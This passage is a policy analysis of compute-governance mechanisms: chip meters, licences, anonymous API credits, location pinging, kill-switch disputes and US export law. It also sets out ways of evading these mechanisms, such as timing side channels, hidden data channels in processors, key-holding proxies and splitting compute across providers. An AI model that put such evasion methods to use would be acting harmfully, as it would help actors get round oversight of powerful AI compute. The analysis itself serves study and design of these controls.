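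Local meters need a red-team test, in which hired attackers try to break the finished design. They might get 200 locked chips, a year and several million dollars. The test would measure the cost of breaking each additional enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne say is hard to estimate. If unlocking a chip costs more than the $30,000 that Chinese universities have paid for an unlocked one, smugglers have little reason to try.

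Inspectors would then get the opened chips mixed with untouched ones. They wouldn't have to recognise every opened chip. If they recognised half, examining 600 chips in a cluster of 10,000 would give them a 95% chance of catching a developer that had opened 100, compared with 300 chips if they recognised them all. For a treaty, the attackers must also fail to copy even one working device key, because one may be enough to certify an entire hidden run.

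## What each arrangement reveals and who can cut off use

Moving a meter from a cloud company into a chip changes how much other people learn about the user and can change who is able to stop the user's work. This is the third main disagreement between supporters of local meters and supporters of central records. A design can protect the user's privacy while making it easier for someone else to cut off use, or the reverse.

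Dalrymple distinguishes three standard properties from computer security. Confidentiality means nobody else can read your data, integrity means nobody else can change it, and availability means nobody else can erase it or stop you from running a computation. Dalrymple would leave the owner of an AI chip in charge of confidentiality and integrity but give a governing authority control over availability.

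Offline licences fit this pattern, because an issuer can stop a chip by withholding the next licence while knowing almost nothing about the chip's work. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres, does the reverse. Nvidia says that software on each server sends readings of power, temperature, utilisation and faults to its cloud service, but that the software is read-only and can't change the machine's configuration.

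### Who learns what

The table shows what each party learns if the design works as intended and nobody leaks anything.

| Arrangement | Provider | Issuer | Regulator | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central records | A cloud company sees the customer's name, chips, hours and chip readings; an API company sees the name and every request | No separate issuer | What the provider reports or the law lets the regulator demand | Nothing |
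| Meters inside chips | A company hosting the chips sees what it sees today | The manufacturer knows which key belongs to which chip | A signed total, or only a statement that the total is below a limit | The same statement, if the owner publishes it |
| Local meters with issued licences | A company hosting the chips sees what it sees today | Each chip's ID, the number of licences and the renewal dates | The issuer's log, which gives an upper limit on compute | Nothing |
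| Anonymous API credits | Every request, but not which customer sent it | Who bought how many credits, and when | Total sales, and whatever the provider reports | Nothing, or the size and date of each deposit if customers pay through a blockchain |

A competitor or a foreign government could learn a lot from a log of licences. If a company that has been renewing 2,000 month-long licences suddenly asks for 20,000, it has probably installed 18,000 more chips and may be about to train a much larger model. A chip meter can reveal less, because the owner can release a single statement about a model's compute long after finishing the work.

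### Clues that link anonymous requests

An anonymous credit hides who paid, but the provider still sees the request and how the server handled it. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, former Hugging Face engineer omarespejel listed several clues that could link a customer's requests to one another.

One clue is the number of tokens in each answer. Another is the wait before the first token appears, which grows with the length of the prompt. The wait also depends on the cache, where a server stores its calculations for recently processed text. If a new request begins with the same text, the server reuses them and starts answering sooner. A third clue is the acceptance rate in speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model accepts or rejects them. This rate varies with the subject and the type of task.

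The engineer argued that even if the cryptography worked perfectly, a simple clustering algorithm, which groups similar records, could use such clues to link a customer's requests. The engineer compared this to attacks on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, in which researchers matched traffic with about 96% accuracy. But those attacks match two ends of one connection, which is easier than linking separate requests sent days apart.

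The example of a shared cache is more convincing. According to the same comment, vLLM, a program for running language models, had a flaw that let an attacker learn from response times whether two requests began with the same eight tokens. Given one request that shared those tokens and one that didn't, the attacker could tell which was which about 99% of the time. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0, but the engineer expects any server with a shared cache to leak this information unless its designers prevent it.

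Timing matters most when the observer can't read the prompts. A provider usually can, and chat software often resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the provider can link those requests by reading them. Separate conversations are harder to link, but writing habits and personal details, such as an employer or an illness, can still connect them. The engineer accepts that language models are getting better at matching anonymous texts to authors, and cites work that searched among tens of thousands of candidates. Another participant concluded that the problem is unsolvable because anyone who uses a service for long enough will reveal who they are.

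Supporters have a partial answer to each leak. Billing by fixed size classes hides some of the differences between requests. Four classes of prompt length and four of answer length give 16 combinations, so if a service received 160,000 requests an hour, spread evenly, each would look the same on the bill as about 10,000 others. Real requests would be less evenly spread, so someone who often sent very long prompts would be easier to pick out.

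Padding hides differences in how long answers take. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds. In the 512-token class, the server would pad that answer to the limit, so every customer would wait about ten seconds.

Size classes and padding can't hide an answer's true length from the company whose computers generate it. Hiding it from that company takes secure hardware, such as the confidential computing some cloud companies sell. The engineer treats hidden payments and hidden prompts as separate layers of protection, neither enough alone. This is a fair reply to the objection that anonymous credits are pointless, but it makes the credits depend on hardware in the provider's own building. That hardware may not resist physical tampering, so it protects better against a curious employee than against a provider determined to look.

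### Checking a meter for hidden channels

A guarantee processor may have access to a company's model weights and training data, so the company needs to know that the processor sends out only the agreed certificate.

The most reliable check on what a chip reveals is physical. Dalrymple wants every core function to work behind a data diode, a connection that lets data in but not out. The chip could still receive new rules and signed satellite signals, which it would use to work out its location without replying. The owner wouldn't have to trust the chip's software, because it would have no way to send a secret message.

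But a regulator on the other side of the diode would get no reports either, even though the chip could enforce a rule about location or compute. This would give the owner the strongest privacy of any arrangement while leaving the authority with full power to stop the work. The diode also rules out Petrie's security blocks, which must send out random numbers before they can receive a licence.

If the owner does have to send out a certificate, they can insist on a fixed format and read it first. The signature is the hardest part to check because many signature schemes use a random number, which a dishonest chip could choose to encode a few bytes of secret data. Some schemes allow only one valid signature for each message, so the chip can't hide data in the signature.

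Owners would also want to check the processor itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing sample chips with an open design and using FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure makes unexpected changes easier to spot. Engineers can also arrange the same logic on it in many ways, so a saboteur at the factory couldn't predict which part of the chip would do which job.

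These checks would not detect a weakness in the published design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They suggest that rival states design the device together and justify every choice to one another, which would make it harder to hide a weakness.

If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two gave the same output. Neither country could then send a secret message alone, but either could shut down the other's chips by making its processor give a wrong output. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge a similar risk of sabotage when several manufacturers supply processors. A majority vote among three processors would prevent any one of them from stopping the chip, though two together still could.

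According to Aarne and Petrie, owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This is an advantage over secret surveillance, but a much smaller one if an owner who refuses does not get the next licence.

### How many signatures it takes to stop a chip

A common response to fears of abuse is to divide the power among several parties, so that k of n key holders must sign a licence or a new rule. Whether a high k protects the owner depends on what they are signing.

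If six governments hold keys and a chip needs signatures from k of them to keep running, any 7 − k of them can stop it by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed, out of six | Refusals that stop the chip | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |

For licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of a set of major states, so that disabling anyone's chips would take agreement among all of them. This makes security weak, because a thief would need only one key, and one friendly government could keep a smuggler's chips running. Buterin's weekly scheme instead requires signatures from all three bodies, so any one of them could stop every machine the scheme covers.

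A higher k, however, makes new restrictions harder to impose. If changing the rules takes four of six governments, any four can impose a rule on the other two, and any three can block one. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie give n − k, which is one too few.) Aarne and Petrie expect every major state to demand enough votes for a veto, so they prefer a small group of approvers who must all sign. The drawback is that the government least worried about the risks can then block any rule stricter than it wants.

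In the basic design, each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, so that owners can't stay on an old version. If the approvers can't agree on the next set, every chip locks. A government that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers, perhaps a majority or even one, extend the current rules. But if one approver is enough, a government could publicly sign stricter rules and quietly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could attest to which version of the rules they run, though a government could claim that the chips still running the old version had been lost. With only three approvers, a majority requirement would let any two threaten the third with a shutdown.

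Dalrymple wants rules that can change as often as every ten minutes, to allow a response to an emergency. This speed would also help someone abuse the system, so Dalrymple would let the approvers permanently give up the power to make certain kinds of rule. Aarne and Petrie like the idea but doubt that anyone could write a precise enough ban on, say, rules that favour particular countries. A simpler version lets owners decline any update, so they would accept only changes that gave them more freedom. The regulator then couldn't tighten the rules if a new danger appeared.

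### Work that nobody could forbid

Aarne and Petrie also propose a baseline, a minimum of computing that no later vote could take away, and compare it to a bill of rights. A small group of chips with a slow network connection could run anything. Larger groups could always run work that the authorities had once approved, such as answering questions with a model that had passed safety tests.

The small groups could be quite useful without being much of a threat. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could analyse a hospital's scans but would need about 99 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The danger is that someone might join many such groups together. Newer training methods need little traffic between sites, so the limit on the network connection would have to be very tight to prevent this.

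With a baseline, a government that lost a vote could no longer build frontier models, but its hospitals and chatbots would keep working. This might make governments more willing to accept a system without a veto. But Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very difficult to build and don't expect it in early versions, so the first licensing systems would be the most able to cut off harmless work.

### The dispute over kill switches

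China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia sells in China. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the regulator said American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include tracking, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, and quotes Nvidia's reply that its chips give nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

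Nvidia followed this with a broader argument in August. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* warns that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure in chips that run medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit it. Nvidia compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner chooses and controls it.

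Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted communications but gave the US government a way to decrypt them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people distrusted the product because the government had access. This is good evidence that a deliberate weakness can backfire, but the Clipper Chip was designed to let the government read private messages, whereas a kill switch would give someone the power to disable equipment.

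The warning about a single point of failure applies to offline licences, because if an issuer's key were lost, every chip that depends on it would eventually stop. It is a weaker argument against an openly published design with several signers and a baseline, and it doesn't apply to read-only reporting, which Nvidia itself offers.

Nvidia's denial also concerns its current chips. A firmware update could add a shutdown mechanism later, as in Petrie's licensing design. An owner can refuse to install the update, but a laboratory that found no kill switch in an H20 today couldn't rule out one in a later version. Sharma (2026) writes in *'Kill switch'* that there is no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it remotely disabled a customer's chips over export rules, which suggests that such shutdowns are at least not routine.

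Some American lawmakers want to go beyond reporting a chip's location. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports that location signals can reveal smuggling only after it has happened and can't disconnect the chip. Congressman Bill Foster therefore plans a bill for early 2027 that would require a valid licence to run a chip.

### Monitoring as a condition of export

Software can help a government cut off computing power even if it can't disable anything itself. In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao examine a draft American rule that journalists described in March 2026. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced lighter controls, but Yao and Li expected that even they would have to pass identity checks and perhaps let the United States track their chips. Larger buyers would have had to reveal who was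 renting their computers and the models' internal structure, and American officials might have inspected servers and logs in other countries. Yao and Li argue that such data centres would be on a country's own soil but increasingly operate as an American "enclave".

The cut-off in this case would come through the law. Under General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules, anyone who knows a chip is involved in a violation must not take part in any transaction involving that chip. Yao and Li note that this applies to service providers as well as users. A data centre that moved its chips without permission could therefore lose repairs and support even if nobody switched the chips off.

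The US government withdrew the draft that same month, so part of the analysis concerns requirements that never took effect. Yao and Li also doubt that tracking would achieve its aim, because a chip can stay in its approved location while someone in China rents it over the internet. But Nvidia has since adopted something similar. On 30 November 2026, it announced it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department could check which chips they had and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A year earlier, Nvidia had presented the software as an optional service.

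TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse. Nvidia can stop selling to them, as it did with Megaspeed. A company cut off this way can keep using the chips it has, whereas an expired licence would stop those chips from working.

### Banning a customer without a name

Anonymous credits raise the opposite problem, because a provider may be unable to cut someone off even when it has good reason to. If a customer with an ordinary account asks for help building a weapon, the provider can close the account. With anonymous credits, it can refuse that request but can't link it to the customer's next one. Hiding the prompts in secure hardware makes this worse, since the provider's staff can't read the request, and any misuse filter would have to run inside the protected area.

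Crapis and Buterin propose a second deposit to discourage misuse. The customer puts D + S into the smart contract, where D pays for calls and S is a guarantee of good behaviour. If a request breaks the provider's rules, the provider can have the contract burn S by sending it to an address from which nobody can recover it.

The provider can't keep S, because that would give it a reason to accuse honest customers. Each burn appears on the blockchain with the nullifier of the offending request and any evidence the provider chooses to include. Anyone can therefore see how often a provider burns deposits, while the customers stay anonymous.

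As first posted, the proposal doesn't explain how the contract would identify which deposit to burn. The provider gives the contract the customer's nullifier, but nullifiers are designed so that nobody can connect them to a depositor. One fix would be to make customers prove, before withdrawing S, that none of their nullifiers is on the burned list. A customer who had made 10,000 calls would need a proof covering all of them. To exclude a customer immediately, the provider would have to ask for such a proof with every call, which would be slow.

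Burning the deposit removes the provider's profit from a false accusation, but the provider loses nothing by making one. If its filter wrongly flagged one request in 100,000, a customer who made 10,000 requests would have about a 10% chance of losing the deposit. To appeal, the customer might have to publish the prompt, which could reveal who they are. The public can see how many deposits a provider burns each month, but not whether the customers had broken the rules.

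The deposit also makes misuse cost money but does not prevent it. If S is $100 and the provider detects one violation in ten, each violation costs the customer $10 on average. That would discourage pranksters but not a well-funded criminal, who could make a new deposit after each burn.

One participant in the discussion objected that know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering rules would prevent companies such as OpenAI from adopting the system, and that society will insist on such checks for AI agents too. Another asked how a provider would handle W-9 forms, which American businesses use to collect taxpayer details. Neither cited a law that forbids anonymous API use, and the rules differ between countries and types of business.

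The objection is strongest against anonymous deposits. Checking buyers' identities when selling Anonymous Credit Tokens would satisfy a know-your-customer rule, but the provider still couldn't comply with a court order to identify which customer asked about a particular virus. Lawmakers who want providers to be able to comply with such orders will have to give up unlinkable requests, at least for the models that could do the most harm.

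### A linking contest and a shutdown drill

A contest could measure how much privacy anonymous credits provide. A thousand volunteers would each send 100 ordinary requests over three months, in separate conversations. Attackers would get the provider's log and try to work out which requests came from the same person. Two requests picked at random would have about a 0.1% chance of coming from the same person.

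The attackers would first see the full prompts, then only their times and lengths, and finally only requests padded to fixed sizes. If they could still link most requests in the last round, anonymous credits would offer little more privacy than an ordinary account. If they succeeded only when they could read the prompts, improving secure hardware would matter most.

To test inspections of chip meters, engineers from one country could build hidden channels into some of the guarantee processors in a batch, then give the whole batch to a laboratory in a rival country. If the laboratory found nearly all the altered processors, owners would have good reason to trust the inspections. If it missed many, a company with valuable secrets should insist on a data diode.

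Testing the argument about power would require a drill on a working cluster that runs both a large training job and a hospital's diagnostic software. One key holder would refuse to sign, and another would pretend to have lost its key. The organisers would record whether the training stopped, how long the hospital's software kept running and how quickly the remaining key holders could restore service. If the hospital's software stopped, Nvidia's case against built-in controls would be hard to rebut.

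## What can be built now and what governments are adopting

Supporters of local meters and supporters of central records also disagree about timing. A government that wants to oversee AI computing this year has to use provider records and the features of existing chips. If it waits, it may get a better metering device, but companies will install millions more chips in the meantime, and most of those chips will never have the device.

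| Mechanism | What exists | Time to wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Bills, identity checks and chip readings at large cloud companies | Very little, once a regulator decides what it wants |
| Location checks by software | Working software for recent Nvidia chips | Months to a year |
| Anonymous API credits | Draft standards and demonstrations | Depends on whether providers adopt them |
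| Firmware licences | Published designs | Under a year (Petrie), or one to three years (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) |
| Built-in guarantee processors | A prototype that measures power | 3.7 to 7.9 years to become dominant |

The last figure comes from the researchers who proposed flexHEG. It has to allow time for engineers to develop the device, for chipmakers to build it into a new generation of chips, and then for those chips to overtake the older ones. The final stage depends on how fast the world adds computing power. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, nobody retires old chips, and every new chip has a guarantee processor, the new chips would provide half the total after one year, three quarters after two, and 90% after about 3.3.

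Covering half of the chips may be enough for a domestic rule about new data centres, but it is far too little for a treaty, because a country could do its forbidden training on the older, uncovered chips. Even if only a tenth of today's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were uncovered, that would leave two million, far more than a frontier training run needs.

Ansari found that the mechanisms that treaties most need are the least mature. A domestic regulator can make up for a weak meter by questioning staff, auditing accounts and taking a company to court, but rival governments can't use these methods on each other.

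A less ambitious treaty could start sooner. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping their size. The agreement could require data centres to produce usage logs. Chips that attest to their own use could be a further step. Each side would get some warning of what the other was building, and an occasional doubtful log would matter less than under a cap.

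But better technology might not settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. According to *Proving the Negative*, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

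### Products that already make the choice

Nvidia sells chips that can produce a signed report attesting to their identity and software, and customers can choose who checks it. In the hosted version, the customer sends the report to an Nvidia service, which returns a signed verdict. In the local version, the customer's software traces the chip's certificate back to Nvidia and compares the chip's firmware and driver with a list of approved versions.

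Checking locally still depends on Nvidia, which signs the certificates, publishes the approved software versions and keeps the list of cancelled certificates. A customer could save copies of all this and run the check offline, but would miss any later cancellations. Checking locally mainly means that Nvidia doesn't see each report. Either way, the report describes which software the chip is running but doesn't include how many FLOP the chip has performed.

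Intel On Demand comes closer to a real meter. It unlocks optional features in some Xeon processors, and it can also record how much a customer uses those features and put the reading in a certificate that others can verify. According to Intel's notes for the Linux driver, the processor updates this certificate only every eight hours. A customer can get a more recent reading, but without the same proof that it is genuine.

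Intel's meter keeps a running count and occasionally makes a trustworthy copy of it, a compromise much like the one O'Gara and colleagues suggest for AI chips. An eight-hour gap between copies would be acceptable for compute thresholds, since it is only about 1% of a 29-day training run. But Intel's meter covers selected features of an ordinary processor for billing, and counting all the arithmetic on an AI chip would need new engineering.

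Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects the readings centrally. Before the software was released, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it would estimate a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include two older generations.

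CBS News reports that the software now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is equivalent to about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Nvidia also promises to check customers' sites after delivery, so it evidently doesn't expect to rely on software alone.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a message. It needs no satellite receiver and no new hardware on chips that already support attestation.

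1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Nothing travels faster than light, and the signal has to go there and back, so

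d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

where d is the distance, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometres a second) and t is the round-trip time. For a reply that takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 300,000 × 0.020 ÷ 2 = 3,000 kilometres.

| Round trip | Greatest distance in a vacuum | Greatest distance through ordinary optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | about 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | about 1,000 km |
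| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | about 2,000 km |

Light travels through glass at roughly two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so the last column is usually more realistic. A cautious regulator would still use the vacuum figure, since a radio link can carry a signal at almost that speed.

A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can appear farther from the server than it is, but never closer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within ten milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, but a chip in Kuala Lumpur could take 20 milliseconds on a congested network, and that reply wouldn't rule Shenzhen out. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply also adds 150 kilometres to its maximum possible distance. Regulators would therefore need servers fairly close to the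 data centres they want to check, and would repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated location verification on H100s. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The system would work better with a central register of chips, because a server can detect a missing chip only if it has a list of the chips that should reply.

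In September 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits of ping-based checks and physical inspections. It found ping-based checks more cost-effective and concluded that the best approach would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. This makes sense because software can ping every chip daily and an inspector can find out why a chip has stopped responding.

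Joseph Hoefer (2025) argued against location tracking in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, before Nvidia had shown its own version. He warns that smugglers could route location signals through proxies (computers that pass on other people's traffic) and that the system would create new targets for hackers. The objection about proxies is weak if the system times the chip's reply, because a proxy in Malaysia would have to forward the random number to the chip in China and wait for the signature, which makes the reply slower.

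However, a proxy that held a copy of the chip's private key could answer pings without contacting the chip. Tee and Happel try to prevent this in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* by identifying each chip from its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ping checks also show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Smugglers often divert chips at that stage.

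Even a perfect location check certifies only where a chip is. Hoefer gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The GPU would respond to a ping in the same time in either case, and the response would not show whether it had spent the past month idle or helping to train a model above the EU's threshold.

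### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to making location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Bloomberg reporter Eastland wrote on 4 December 2026 that the Chip Security Act had received the last approval it needed to be included in the final version of the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given that approval the day before. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

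Members of both parties introduced the measure in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. By November it was in the Senate's defence bill with two other measures on chip exports, but President Trump had not publicly endorsed any of them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

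The most recent official text is a House amendment from 28 June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It should be a good guide to the act, though perhaps not an exact one, because Eastland's sources said that negotiators had made minimal changes to the chip bills in the final talks. The amendment would direct Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

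Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips;
- timed replies to a trusted server.

An American company that certifies its own chips would have to show that it keeps control of them at all times, including during repairs and disposal. The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, such as requiring ping checks in Malaysia but accepting written statements from a large American cloud company. The act therefore leaves the choice between central records and local devices to the department.

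The act settles the argument about timing, at least for the first stage, because Commerce must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. It couldn't base the first rules on a guarantee processor that might exist in 2030. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the deadlines would be as follows.

| Requirement | Time allowed | Approximate deadline |
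|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rules and compulsory mechanisms | One year | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce wants them | Two more years | End of 2030 |

If a fully funded flexHEG programme began now, its devices would be dominant by the autumn of 2030 on the optimistic estimate of 3.7 years, in time for the last deadline, and by late 2034 on the pessimistic one. Congress would thus use existing tools first and leave some room for better ones, though the text provides no money for Commerce to develop them.

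None of the listed mechanisms measures computation. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July 2025, shows wording that would have had Commerce study "workload verification" and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. None of that wording is in the 2026 text. Commerce could still study other ways to prevent unauthorised use, but the bill would not specifically instruct it to find out what exported chips are doing.

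The act's most useful contribution to metering may be a register of exported chips. Commerce could record each chip's location and current user, and could require the companies that design, sell or distribute chips to supply the information. Random inspections, chip-specific licences and a full account of a country's computing power all depend on such a register. The act wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so the register would leave out many of the largest training clusters.

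Commerce could also waive the requirements. It would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis, and find, among other things, that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness. Chipmakers that lose sales to foreign rivals would have reason to ask for a waiver.

The government's costs look small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. The estimate leaves out most of what chipmakers might spend, because the conditions of an export licence don't count as a "mandate" under the budget rules. Ten people could handle reports from companies but couldn't visit many of the world's data centres, which is another reason to expect Commerce to rely on ping checks and companies' own statements.

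### Kill switches and the industry's objections

The dispute with China over kill switches made lawmakers careful about shutdown features. Under the June text, the act does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or mechanisms that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security.

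The clause prevents anyone from reading the act as an order to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid chipmakers from including one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, therefore overstates the clause when it describes it as an explicit ban on kill switches. Another part of the clause leaves Commerce's existing enforcement powers under export law unchanged. The clause doesn't guarantee foreign customers that no future rule will shut down their chips.

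The industry's main objection has been that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Hoefer adds that honest companies would bear the cost of tracking systems and false alarms while experienced smugglers evaded the tracking.

Nvidia's engineers were apparently less doubtful in private. Congressman Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the act, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course the company could do it, according to Infobae, which draws on an article in MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. His account alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia has since ordered some of its own customers to use software that can report chips'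 locations for government audits, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the idea is unworkable.

The objection about smugglers is stronger. The act would apply only to chips exported after the rules take effect, not to the hundreds of thousands that smugglers may already have delivered. A smuggler could also keep a new chip offline. Commerce would then know that the chip had stopped replying, which is more than it often knows today, but it would still have to find the chip and couldn't stop it from working.

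### Foster's licensing plan

Foster, who designed chips when he worked as a physicist, wanted to close that gap from the start. In 2025, Reuters reported that he was planning a bill that would have regulators track exported chips and would also prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export law. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking requirement.

Foster plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before going online. He will be in the majority from January, when the Democrats take control of the House. The bill would still have to overcome the same fears of remote shutdown that shaped the wording of the current act.

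The plan resembles offline licensing, but Congress could write it in very different ways. If a chip checked for a permanent licence each time it started, a smuggled chip without one would be useless, but a licensed owner could compute without limit. This would enforce export controls but wouldn't show whether an owner had crossed a compute threshold. If each licence instead covered a set number of clock cycles or FLOP, as in Petrie's design, the issuer's log would also put an upper limit on how much computing customers could have done. However, the issuer would have much more power over lawful customers.

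Petrie's one-year estimate for a firmware version is plausible for cooperative owners. But it is little help in predicting how long the check would withstand smugglers with a large financial reason to break it. Lawmakers could find out by paying for a red-team test before they vote.

### Chips that foreign companies rent

Location checks can't stop a company in China from renting a chip in Malaysia, so the United States has had to address remote access through rules about customers.

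The Commerce Department withdrew the March 2026 draft, which would have tied even small exports to monitoring, and issued a new rule that took effect on 19 November. The new rule relies mainly on the records of suppliers and data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

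Total processing performance, or TPP, multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. At the European Commission's peak figure, an H100 working with 16-bit numbers has

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

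This limit is much easier to apply than a limit on training compute, because it depends only on which chips a customer can use. The data centre operator can read the figure from its contract without estimating utilisation, classifying the work or adding up months of use. But this simplicity means the limit applies to a cluster answering customers' questions in much the same way as to one training a new model. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

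Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers and keep records of the answers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

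The duties continue after the chips are delivered. A data centre that starts renting existing chips to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence, even if it bought them for another customer. Companies already renting out chips this way have 90 days to get one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers data centres that use their chips to train or supply models for such companies, which stops a customer from paying an intermediary to do the training.

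Splitting compute among providers is still a weakness. Linked data centres that share work count as one, but a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of 14 unconnected companies. Those 9,800 chips could reach the EU's threshold in about a month. If the customer used them for a single training run, the sites would arguably be linked, but Commerce would have to compare the companies' customer records to notice the link.

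The rule may also exceed Commerce's legal powers. The department had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that Commerce had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed a new law to regulate this service. A data centre that lost a valuable contract could cite both facts in a court challenge to the rule.

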